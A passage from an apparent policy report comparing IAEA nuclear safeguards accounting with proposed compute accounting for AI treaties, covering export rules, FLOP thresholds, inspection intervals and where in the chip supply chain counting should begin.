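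The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data center operator must obtain authorization if it starts to provide restricted access after the chips arrive, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that export law already controlled, even if the chip doesn't move. That comes close to the IAEA's idea of misuse, although the American rule depends mainly on who the user is. One exception is based on purpose and waives the license requirement for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

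Suppliers must find out how a data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. This is somewhat like "purposes unknown" in the nuclear definition, since BIS does not have to prove what the chips were for.

The rest of the rule deals mostly with physical shipments. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. The United Arab Emirates has a separate license requirement, with a presumption of approval and an exemption for preapproved companies. The rule also tightens controls on chip manufacturers and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era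 system of worldwide chip licenses that was never enforced.

The rule may not last in full. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without it. Data centers that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) leaves open what happens to those that apply and do not receive one.

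The rule is a weak form of accountancy because it requires companies to collect information about customers but does not provide for inspectors to measure how much computing power a customer received. A data center that lied convincingly about its customers could meet the paperwork requirements while breaking the rule.

### Cases that strain the definitions

A developer could stay under a limit by dividing the work. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer spreads one run over four data centers, each of which performs 3 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ exceeds the cap, but no single site does, and all four could report their own work truthfully. The treaty would have to apply the cap to the whole run and require each site to report which run its work belongs to. The American rule similarly adds up the computing capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources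 or workloads. If the sites are in different countries, someone also has to compare the national accounts, as the IAEA does with shipments and receipts.

Fine-tuning poses the opposite problem, because it may use very little compute. A developer might train a permitted model, declare it correctly, and then train it a little further on data about cyberattacks. If this took 2,000 accelerator-hours, the 10,000-chip cluster could do it in 12 minutes, using about 0.03 percent of its monthly hours. This is clearly misuse under a definition based on purpose, but it probably doesn't violate a cap on FLOP. A treaty should still count fine-tuning toward the original model's total, or developers could stop just below the cap and continue under another name. But no realistic balance of hours would reveal 12 minutes of forbidden work. To enforce a rule based on purpose, inspectors would have to test the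 model itself (subgoal 1B), and they can only test the versions they know about.

If a treaty restricts only training and allows any amount of inference, the obvious way to hide a secret training run is to declare it as inference. The boundary is also unclear in honest cases. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and developers then adjust it according to how good the answers were. Producing the answers is inference, but it is also part of making the new model. The sensible rule is to count such work as training when its results go into a model, regardless of which chips did it. Inspectors would then need to know what happened to the outputs, which a record of chip-hours doesn't show. The IAEA's definition of misuse includes undeclared use even if it's harmless. By the same standard, ordinary inference that an operator forgot to declare would count as misuse. But a data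 center may run many small jobs for many customers, so a treaty would need a minimum size below which jobs don't have to be declared.

Copied weights fall outside both definitions. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set in training, can run the model without training it again. Copying them moves no chips and uses almost no compute, so both the chip account and the hours account stay in balance. A treaty meant to stop the transfer of dangerous models would need a separate rule, backed by computer security. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of certain model weights, but its repeal ended those controls. BIS can still restrict some transfers indirectly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new license requirement extends to a data center whose customer supplies AI models to a Chinese company, if the exporter has reason to know of it. Inspectors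 can also look for the large number of chips needed to run a stolen model for millions of users, but a recipient who uses it for only a few tasks won't need that many.

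## How much compute would be a significant quantity

The operator of the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could not explain 1.8 million accelerator-hours. How seriously inspectors should treat this gap depends on what someone could do with those hours. For nuclear material, the IAEA compares such gaps with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive.

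### The agency's numbers

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

A state can make bomb parts from the first three materials without enriching them further or putting them through a reactor. Low-enriched uranium needs more enrichment, which always leaves some uranium-235 in the waste stream, so it makes sense that its figure is three times as high.

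The agency uses these values to plan inspections. Inspectors aim to check a plant thoroughly enough to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity during the accounting period, either all at once or in many small removals. The fuel plant in the earlier example had 508 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent, which contains about 20 kg of uranium-235, so losing all of it would not reach the threshold. But at a plant with 300 tonnes of the same uranium on its books, the usual measurement uncertainty of 0.3 percent would amount to 36 kg of uranium-235, nearly half a significant quantity.

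The IAEA's significant quantities include the material that a state would unavoidably lose while converting it and making the parts, so they are larger than the amount in a finished bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a state that copied it and lost a quarter of its material in the process would need to start with 8 kg. Significant quantities also differ from the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions.

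Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that the values are too high. They estimated that skilled designers could build a one-kiloton bomb with about 1 kg of plutonium, an eighth of the agency's figure. Such a bomb would be far weaker than the one dropped on Nagasaki but could still devastate part of a city. If they are right, a state could take enough plutonium for several small bombs before it reached the amount inspectors aim to detect.

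Defenders reply that the values describe what a state would need for its first bomb, allowing for ordinary losses in production, rather than the minimum an expert would need. That reply is weakened by the agency's inspection criteria, which assume that any state may already be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Defenders also argue that inspectors would have to measure far more to find a missing kilogram as reliably as they find eight, and that at a large plant the measurement errors alone could exceed a kilogram. These difficulties limit what inspectors can detect, but they don't change how much plutonium a bomb needs.

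### A harm, a unit and a link

To set a similar figure for compute, negotiators would have to define the harm they want to prevent, choose a unit, and know how many units it takes to cause that harm. For nuclear weapons, the harm is one explosive, the unit is the kilogram, and the number of kilograms needed is stable because it depends on physics.

Governments disagree about which harm to prevent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The American rule on remote access is meant to keep computing power from certain foreign companies. A government that mainly feared AI-assisted cyberattacks might choose yet another amount.

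The size of a training run is often used as a proxy for harm because it is easier to specify. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how to verify a limit on training run size, though they said size is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. They thought an ideal agreement might instead require developers to get international approval for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.

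The unit for a significant quantity of compute can be FLOP, which measures the use of chips, or H100-equivalents, which measure a stock of them. American export rules measure a stock in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824.

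The link between compute and harm is the weakest part of the analogy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, argues that compute determines what an AI system can do much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. This comparison is reasonable for developers who use similar methods in the same year. But a significant quantity is based on the minimum material needed for one bomb, and nobody knows the equivalent minimum of compute for a dangerous model.

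Compute accounting still needs a figure for a significant quantity. Scher and Thiergart describe a process that ends with the operator showing that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation, so the parties have to agree beforehand on how many chip-hours would be enough for one.

### Thresholds in law and in draft

The EU uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to decide which developers have extra duties, and state laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ in the same way. A developer can legally exceed either threshold if it meets those duties. Lawmakers chose these figures to mark roughly where closer attention should begin, not to estimate how much compute could safely go missing.

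The American export rule of November 2026 comes closer to the nuclear term "significant quantity". According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule covers remote access to a "significant volume of computing power", which means more than 12 million TPP. At 15,824 TPP per H100, that is about 758 H100s, close to the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA. According to National Law Review, the count includes access that a restricted company gets through an intermediary.

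The same agency used a higher number in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since repealed. That rule exempted shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year because amounts that low didn't pose significant national security risks, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). This is about 1,700 H100s, and a recipient could have received as many again the next year. The older figure limited yearly shipments, while the newer one limits how much capacity restricted companies can use, so the difference between them doesn't show that the agency changed its estimate of the danger.

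The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limits. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires developers to get approval for runs above 10²². It separately limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so a treaty could not take those weights back but could limit large modifications.

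Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose 10²⁴ because it was slightly below the training compute of strong models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴), and because they expected models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of the time.

Their treaty also requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. Few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. A lower limit would catch more cheating, but Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Like the IAEA's values, the limit is a compromise between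 what could be dangerous and what inspectors can manage.

A limit on cluster size fails if developers can combine small clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers might use several sites with around 5,000 chips each for one large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. The draft treaty therefore treats chips at different sites as one cluster if they work on a job together or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second. It also counts the chips' memory, to make it harder to spread forbidden training over many small clusters.

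### From chips to FLOP

Thresholds in chips can be compared with thresholds in FLOP only over a stated time, so the earlier formula needs chips and seconds in place of accelerator-hours:

FLOP = chips × top speed per second × utilization × time in seconds

For 750 H100s at 40 percent utilization on 16-bit numbers:

750 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

At that rate, the chips need about 34 million seconds, or 390 days, to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives the same calculation for the other thresholds and the number of accelerator-hours each would take.

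| Training compute | Use of the threshold | H100 accelerator-hours | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 7,000 | 9 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models | 70,000 | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on new training | 700,000 | 39 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 7 million | 13 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | US state laws | 70 million | Nearly 11 years |

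AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, so a company with 750 H100s would have to replace them long before it reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The American export rule's threshold would be very strict if the rule were aimed only at the largest training runs. It makes more sense as a limit on smaller runs, further training of existing models, and running models for users.

These times depend on the assumed number format and utilization. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, the same 750 chips would be two and a half times as fast and would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five months. The draft treaty counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers can't lower their count through their choice of number format. Inspectors who find hours missing should assume that the chips ran fast, just as the IAEA assumes that a state has the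 skills to use what it diverts.

### A number that shrinks

A plutonium bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium. In too small a piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another atom, and the chain reaction dies out. Designers can use less if they compress the metal or surround it with a material that reflects neutrons, which is why the IAEA and its critics can disagree about how many kilograms should count as a significant quantity. But plutonium's physical properties have not changed since 1945, and no known design would produce a nuclear explosion from a few grams.

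Nobody has shown how little compute is enough to train a model to a given level of capability. There must be some minimum, because learning from data requires processing it. But training is a search for a good set of weights, and a better method can find equally good ones with fewer operations. A developer can also reduce training compute by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, starting from weights that someone else has published, or letting a finished model work longer on each question.

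Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They base this on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. The table shows how much compute would later be enough to match the ability of a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

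| Years from now | Slow progress (1.8 times a year) | Central estimate (3 times) | Fast progress (5.3 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.8 × 10²² |
| 5 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

At the central rate, work that takes 750 H100s 13 months today would take them about two weeks three years from now. The draft treaty's cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one in that time to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. They therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs.

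The estimates are only a rough guide. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how much harm they can do, and their data end in 2023. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A secret advance of that size would immediately make a threshold too high.

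Whether a threshold should fall also depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous however little compute it takes to train a model that has it, so the threshold has to fall as that amount falls. A rival's military lead would depend on how its models compare with the best ones elsewhere. Since the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, a threshold meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise just as fast.

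To keep its limit tied to a fixed level of danger, a treaty could schedule reductions in its text, for example by dividing the limit by three each year. Companies could plan for the future limits, but after three years the limit would be about five times too low if progress were slow and about five times too high if it were fast. A falling limit on clusters would also keep extending the rules to owners who were exempt when they bought their chips. The draft treaty leaves adjustments to a technical body, whose director could change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

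The alternative is to base the limits on what models can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, someone may have copied it. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is still in its early stages. Capability limits are even less useful to someone checking the accounts, who may find 1.8 million hours missing but have no model to test.

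Capability tests could still help to set the compute threshold. Each year, inspectors could test declared models of different sizes and find the smallest training run that produced a worrying result. They would have to set the significant quantity of compute well below that, because a cheater might have a more efficient algorithm that the inspectors hadn't seen. The draft treaty's technical body would do something similar, evaluating models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and using the results to adjust the limits. Testing seems better than a fixed schedule, provided that the parties trust the testers and accept that the limits may fall at short notice.

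### How exact the books would have to be

A lower threshold requires more accurate accounts. The 1.8 million unexplained hours at the 10,000-chip cluster could supply about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under the assumptions in the table of training thresholds. That is more than twice the draft treaty's limit for new models but about a quarter of the EU's threshold.

An operator wouldn't have to take the hours all at once, because developers can save a half-trained model and continue later. Hiding 58,500 hours a month, or 0.8 percent of the cluster's total, would yield 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would have to hide the whole cluster's work for almost ten months, which should show up even in crude accounts. The whole cluster could perform 10²² FLOP in 42 minutes, which is too little time to be detectable from any realistic balance of hours.

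The significant quantity may also have to be much smaller than the legal limit on training. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer openly trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would need only another 10²⁴ FLOP in secret, or about 700,000 accelerator-hours, to reach the limit. Inspectors who looked only for gaps of 10²⁵ FLOP or more in the accounts would miss this.

To define a significant quantity in chips, the parties to a treaty would also have to decide how long a loss may go unnoticed. Eight kilograms of stolen plutonium does not increase over time, but a stolen chip can keep performing operations until someone finds it. At 40 percent utilization, 800 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and 3,200 could do it in three months.

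## How quickly a loss must be found

The IAEA's model agreement calls for "timely detection" of diversion but does not define "timely". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) traces the agency's figures to an advisory group of safeguards experts, which proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The figures are based on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the finished metal parts of a bomb.

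The agency assumes that the state has prepared well. It already has the secret workshops it needs, has practiced on a substitute material, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The estimate leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives these conversion times, along with the timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion:

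| Diverted material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

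A state with plutonium metal only has to cast and machine it to make weapon components. A state with irradiated fuel must first separate the plutonium from highly radioactive waste, and one with low-enriched uranium must enrich it further or irradiate it in a reactor.

The timeliness goals determine how often inspectors visit. The fuel plant in the earlier example handles only low-enriched uranium, so the yearly physical inventory is frequent enough. A store of plutonium powder needs a check every month. Inspectors use these interim checks to look for an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and rely on the yearly balance to reveal a series of small diversions. In practice, according to the American think tank FDD (2017), the agency gives more weight to being able to detect a missing significant quantity over the whole year than to meeting the timeliness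 goal.

Cochran considered the conversion time for metal realistic, because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. But he found it puzzling that the goal for detecting a loss of the same material was a month, which would leave a state about three weeks to spare after making the parts. He also thought that even a month was far too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff must write a report and its board must then refer the matter to the UN Security Council. A late discovery may still have some value, since the agreement also aims to deter states through the risk of early detection. How much that risk deters them depends on how other governments would respond.

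### Different schedules for different states

The agency's standard inspection rules, which date from the late 1980s, assume that any state might have the secret facilities for making a bomb. The agency could already allow more time to detect a loss in states that had received the broader conclusion, which covers all of a state's nuclear material. A state without a hidden reprocessing plant cannot quickly extract plutonium from spent fuel.

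The IAEA (2014) told its board that the standard rules had led inspectors to focus on completing a list of activities rather than on what they were supposed to detect. It planned instead to analyze the plausible paths by which each state could obtain weapon material. In one example, a state diverts uranium from a declared conversion plant, secretly makes targets from it, irradiates them in a declared research reactor, and separates the plutonium at a hidden plant. Inspectors could catch the state at any of these four steps. The IAEA's 2022 glossary accordingly defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on such a path, for instance the time between the diversion and the end of the path.

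Bytchkov and Carlson show how this can loosen the schedule in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*. The standard rules require inspectors to close the balance every year at a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. Waiting until the operator refuels would be more efficient, but refuelling usually happens less than once a year. The agency may now wait if it is satisfied with its checks on the other steps, such as the state's ability to separate plutonium.

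By 2016, the agency had updated the 53 customized state approaches that existed in 2014, according to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit. Some governments worried that such approaches could be discriminatory or political. The agency replied that it analyzes a state's technical capabilities and does not judge its intentions.

### From a missing chip to a working model

For compute, the counterpart of conversion time would be the time from the removal of the chips until someone can use the forbidden model. In that time, the thief has to move, install and power the chips, then train and deploy the model.

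Moving 10,000 H100s probably takes days or weeks. They fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, which weigh about 130 kg apiece and about 160 tonnes in total. A few cargo flights could carry them, though smugglers may prefer slower routes through several countries.

How long installation takes depends mainly on whether a building with enough power is ready. Nvidia announced in 2024 that xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days and had begun training 19 days after the first rack arrived. Few builders could match that speed, since xAI had Nvidia's help and no need to hide. But a smaller cluster should be easier to install, and a state could prepare the building in advance. Scher and Thiergart put the power demand of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts and cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts. Someone who controlled one or two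 of these could plausibly have 10,000 chips running within a few weeks.

Training time follows from the formula for converting chips to FLOP. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 59 days | 19 months |
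| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A trained model can be deployed almost immediately. A terabyte of weights takes less than 15 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, and one or two eight-chip servers can run many large models. Companies usually take longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. A cheater could skip the safety testing, but probably not all of the adjustment.

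### How often inspectors would have to count

The worst case for inspectors is a theft on the day after a count, because the thief then has until the next count before anyone notices. To stop the training in time, inspectors would have to return within:

Longest interval = installation time + training time − response time

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and as many as 10,000 H100s could disappear between counts. If installation takes 19 days, training takes 29, and governments need 14 to confirm the loss and act, inspectors must count the chips every 34 days. If they assume that installation takes no time, the interval falls to 15 days. The IAEA's goals set aside no time for a response. If inspectors leave out both response and installation time, the interval equals the training time, about a month.

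On that simpler basis, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow more than nine months between counts for the same 10,000 chips. Monthly counts would be enough even if 100,000 were missing. Nobody is likely to take 100,000 chips from one site unnoticed, but a state could take 5,000 from each of 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state would accept the extra cost of training on scattered chips. Inspectors therefore have to add up losses across the whole country and base the interval between counts on the total.

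A gradual theft gives inspectors somewhat more time. If inspectors count chips once a year, a thief who took them at a steady rate would need about 1,600 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That is twice as many as a thief who took them all at the start would need, because the average stolen chip would be in use for only half the year.

These intervals are probably too long, since the chips could run faster than the table assumes. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days. Governments that needed 14 days to respond would be too late unless installing the chips delayed the start of the computation.

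Training also has no sharp end point. A partly trained model may already be dangerous, unlike a half-machined piece of plutonium, which is not yet a weapon. If inspectors discover the loss 20 days into a 29-day run, the operator already has a model that has completed more than two-thirds of its planned training.

### When the model already exists

A thief who already has the trained weights of a dangerous model doesn't need time to train one. The weights might be stolen, openly published, or from a model that a developer trained legally but may use only under certain conditions. If installation takes 19 days and the response takes 14, inspectors would have to count the chips every five days. An operator who misuses the chips where they are doesn't need time to install them either.

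Plutonium metal has the shortest conversion time in the agency's table, but a state would still need about a week to shape it into bomb components and would then have to assemble the bomb. Chips can be used as soon as someone installs them and loads the model weights. If each copy of a large model needs one or two servers, 10,000 H100s could run about 600 to 1,250 copies, each handling many requests at once.

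Scher and Thiergart expect that existing models will at times pose substantial risks without further training, and that governing AI will then be much more difficult. They estimate that today's most capable state hacking operations might involve the equivalent of 1,000 people for years and cost up to $1 billion. Future operations could use 100,000 AIs near or above the level of human experts. A thief might also want to train an existing model a little further. At the rate in the table, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for such training, in about seven hours.

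Counting chips can still limit the damage if the harm grows with use. Inspectors who find hidden chips after a month prevent everything the chips would have done later. But finding them that late doesn't help if the forbidden task is short, such as planning a single cyberattack.

### Ways to gain time

Inspectors could detect a theft within hours by monitoring the chips continuously, either with cameras at the exits or with remote checks of each chip's location, if engineers can make those checks secure. Governments would then have most of the 19-day installation period to look for the chips, even if the thief already had the weights. To catch misuse as quickly, inspectors would also need a continuous record of what the chips did.

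More frequent checks would cost more and could produce more false alarms. The IAEA usually accepts a chance of 5 percent or less that a statistical test will indicate a loss when nothing is missing. If a compute inspectorate ran a test with a 5 percent error rate every day, it would get about 18 false alarms a year at each site. It could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more small losses.

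Inspectors could also respond to smaller losses. This works well against training, because a tenth as many chips take ten times as long to train the same model. If the weights already exist, it limits the scale of misuse but gives inspectors no extra time, because a hundred H100s could run 6 to 12 copies of a large model immediately.

The time a state needs to build a hidden site may not give inspectors extra time to find a loss. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that found a state could build a small, crude reprocessing plant in four to six months and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. The IAEA doesn't count on this delay in its standard goals, because the state may have built the plant beforehand. The same caution makes sense for data centers. A state could prepare a hall with a 12-megawatt power supply before it took any chips, and the empty hall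 might not break any rule. Scher and Thiergart think that a state could easily disguise the cooling equipment, and that a 5,000-chip site uses too little power to be detected that way. They would therefore rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centers.

An inspectorate could still allow longer intervals in countries where it had good evidence that no such hall existed, as the IAEA does for states without hidden reprocessing plants. It could commit to searching for secret sites at fixed intervals, though not to finding one within a fixed time. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* describes similar plans at the IAEA to set targets for how often its staff carry out particular analyses and, where possible, visit sites.

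For models that are dangerous to run, protecting the weights may gain more time than counting chips more often. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data center with strong security. A thief who took only chips would then have to train a new model, which would restore the weeks or months in the table. This cannot work for weights a developer has already published.

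## Where in the chip supply chain accounting should begin

The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples was already in the inspectorate's accounts when its operator misused it. Before a chip reaches a data center, it passes through factories in several countries, and an inspectorate has to decide at which factory to start accounting for it. The IAEA had to make the same decision for uranium, which starts as rock in a mine.

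### Why nuclear accounts don't begin at the mine

Paragraph 33 of the IAEA's model agreement excludes material in mining and ore processing from safeguards. Under paragraph 34(c), the full procedures begin when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. They also apply when a state imports material that has reached this point. A mill near the mine usually turns the ore into yellowcake, a powder that is still too impure, so in most cases accounting begins at the conversion plant that purifies it.

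Ore would be very hard to account for. If it contains 0.1 percent uranium, a mine has to dig up 10,000 tonnes of rock to obtain 10 tonnes of uranium, which is one significant quantity of natural uranium. The concentration varies between truckloads, so a small error in the average could hide a lot of uranium. Ore is also many steps away from a bomb, and inspectors have a chance to detect diversion at each later step. Uranium exporters such as South Africa also had a commercial reason to keep inspectors out of their mines.

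A state could, however, send yellowcake to a secret conversion plant without removing anything from its accounts. The model agreement covers part of this gap by requiring states to report imports of such material for nuclear use and exports of it to non-nuclear-weapon states. States that accept the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, must also report the location and capacity of their uranium mines and any large stocks of unpurified uranium. Inspectors can ask to visit, but the protocol does not require detailed accounts for this material. In 2003, the agency also moved the starting point for accounting to an earlier stage within conversion plants, from the finished product to the purified solution.

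### From lithography machine to rack

A lithography machine uses ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on a silicon disc called a wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and sells a few dozen a year. EUV machines would be easy to count, but they correspond to enrichment centrifuges rather than to uranium. A list of them would show how many chips a country could make, but not how many it has made. It would also miss some producers, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips with older machines.

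A chip factory, or fab, takes about three months to process a wafer. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes most AI chips with versions of one process, which probably only two or three plants support. The H100's main processor is an 814-square-millimeter rectangle of silicon, called a die. About 63 of these dies fit on a standard wafer. Some will be defective, and the share that works is called the yield.

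Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers, which gives 63,000 dies. If 80 percent of the dies work but the fab reports a yield of 70 percent, it could hide 6,300 working dies, just as the fuel plant could hide material by inventing waste. This should be easier to catch at a fab, because the fab tests each die and records the result, so inspectors could ask to retest some of the rejects. They would also need a definition of "working", because a die with a few faults can still pass. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on.

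The die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Two or three companies make most of it. Each H100 uses five working stacks, so 44,100 H100 dies would need 220,500 stacks. If the memory makers had delivered 250,000 stacks for these chips, inspectors could ask what happened to the other 29,500. Inspectors need to know the chip model to make this comparison, because an H200 uses six stacks.

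In advanced packaging, a factory mounts the die and the memory side by side on a base that connects them. This produces the first object that can run as an AI chip. Some packages fail, and each failure usually wastes a good die and its memory. If 95 percent of the 44,100 packages succeed, the factory produces 41,895 chips. TSMC packages most of Nvidia's chips itself, but other companies can do this work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*, the American list of approved packaging and test companies, had at least 19 names in June 2025, including Amkor, Intel and Samsung. Not all of them can package the largest AI chips.

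Losses are small after packaging. A manufacturer mounts the chips on boards, usually eight to a board for the H100, and installs the boards in servers. Newer systems, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 with 72 chips, may come as a complete rack.

| Stage | What to count | Main firms | Effect of yield | What escapes if accounts start here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine | Machines | One for EUV | None | Output of older machines |
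| Wafer | Wafers started and finished | TSMC, with about 90 percent of advanced logic chips | Large, since the number of working dies is still unknown | Machines sent to a secret fab |
| Tested die | Working and rejected dies | TSMC and specialist test companies | Known, if the test results are honest | Wafers removed before testing |
| High-bandwidth memory | Finished stacks | Two or three | Some stacks fail | Dies not yet matched with memory |
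| Advanced packaging | Finished chips and failed packages | TSMC and a few others for large AI chips | Small, but failures waste good parts | Bare dies sent to another packager |
| Board | Chips on each board | Dozens | Very small | Loose chips |
| Server | Servers and the chips inside | Dozens | Very small | Loose chips and boards |
| Rack | Racks and the servers inside | Dozens | Very small | Servers sold separately |

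### Wafer, package or server

Starting with servers would be simplest for inspectors, since a server is large, has a serial number and goes to a named customer. It would also have covered the servers in the California and Super Micro cases. But dozens of companies build servers, and a buyer who wanted to avoid the accounting could purchase loose chips and assemble the servers privately.

The largest known leak happened much earlier in the process. According to the US House Select Committee on China, Huawei obtained millions of dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. The dies still had to be packaged with memory, so an account that started at declared packaging plants would have missed them if they were packaged elsewhere.

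Accounting that starts with the wafer would cover such dies and require inspectors at only a few plants. Wafers also need accounting because a thief could move many chips in a small space by stealing them. At 44 working dies each, about 227 wafers would supply a 10,000-chip cluster, and they would fit in about nine of the 25-wafer boxes that fabs use.

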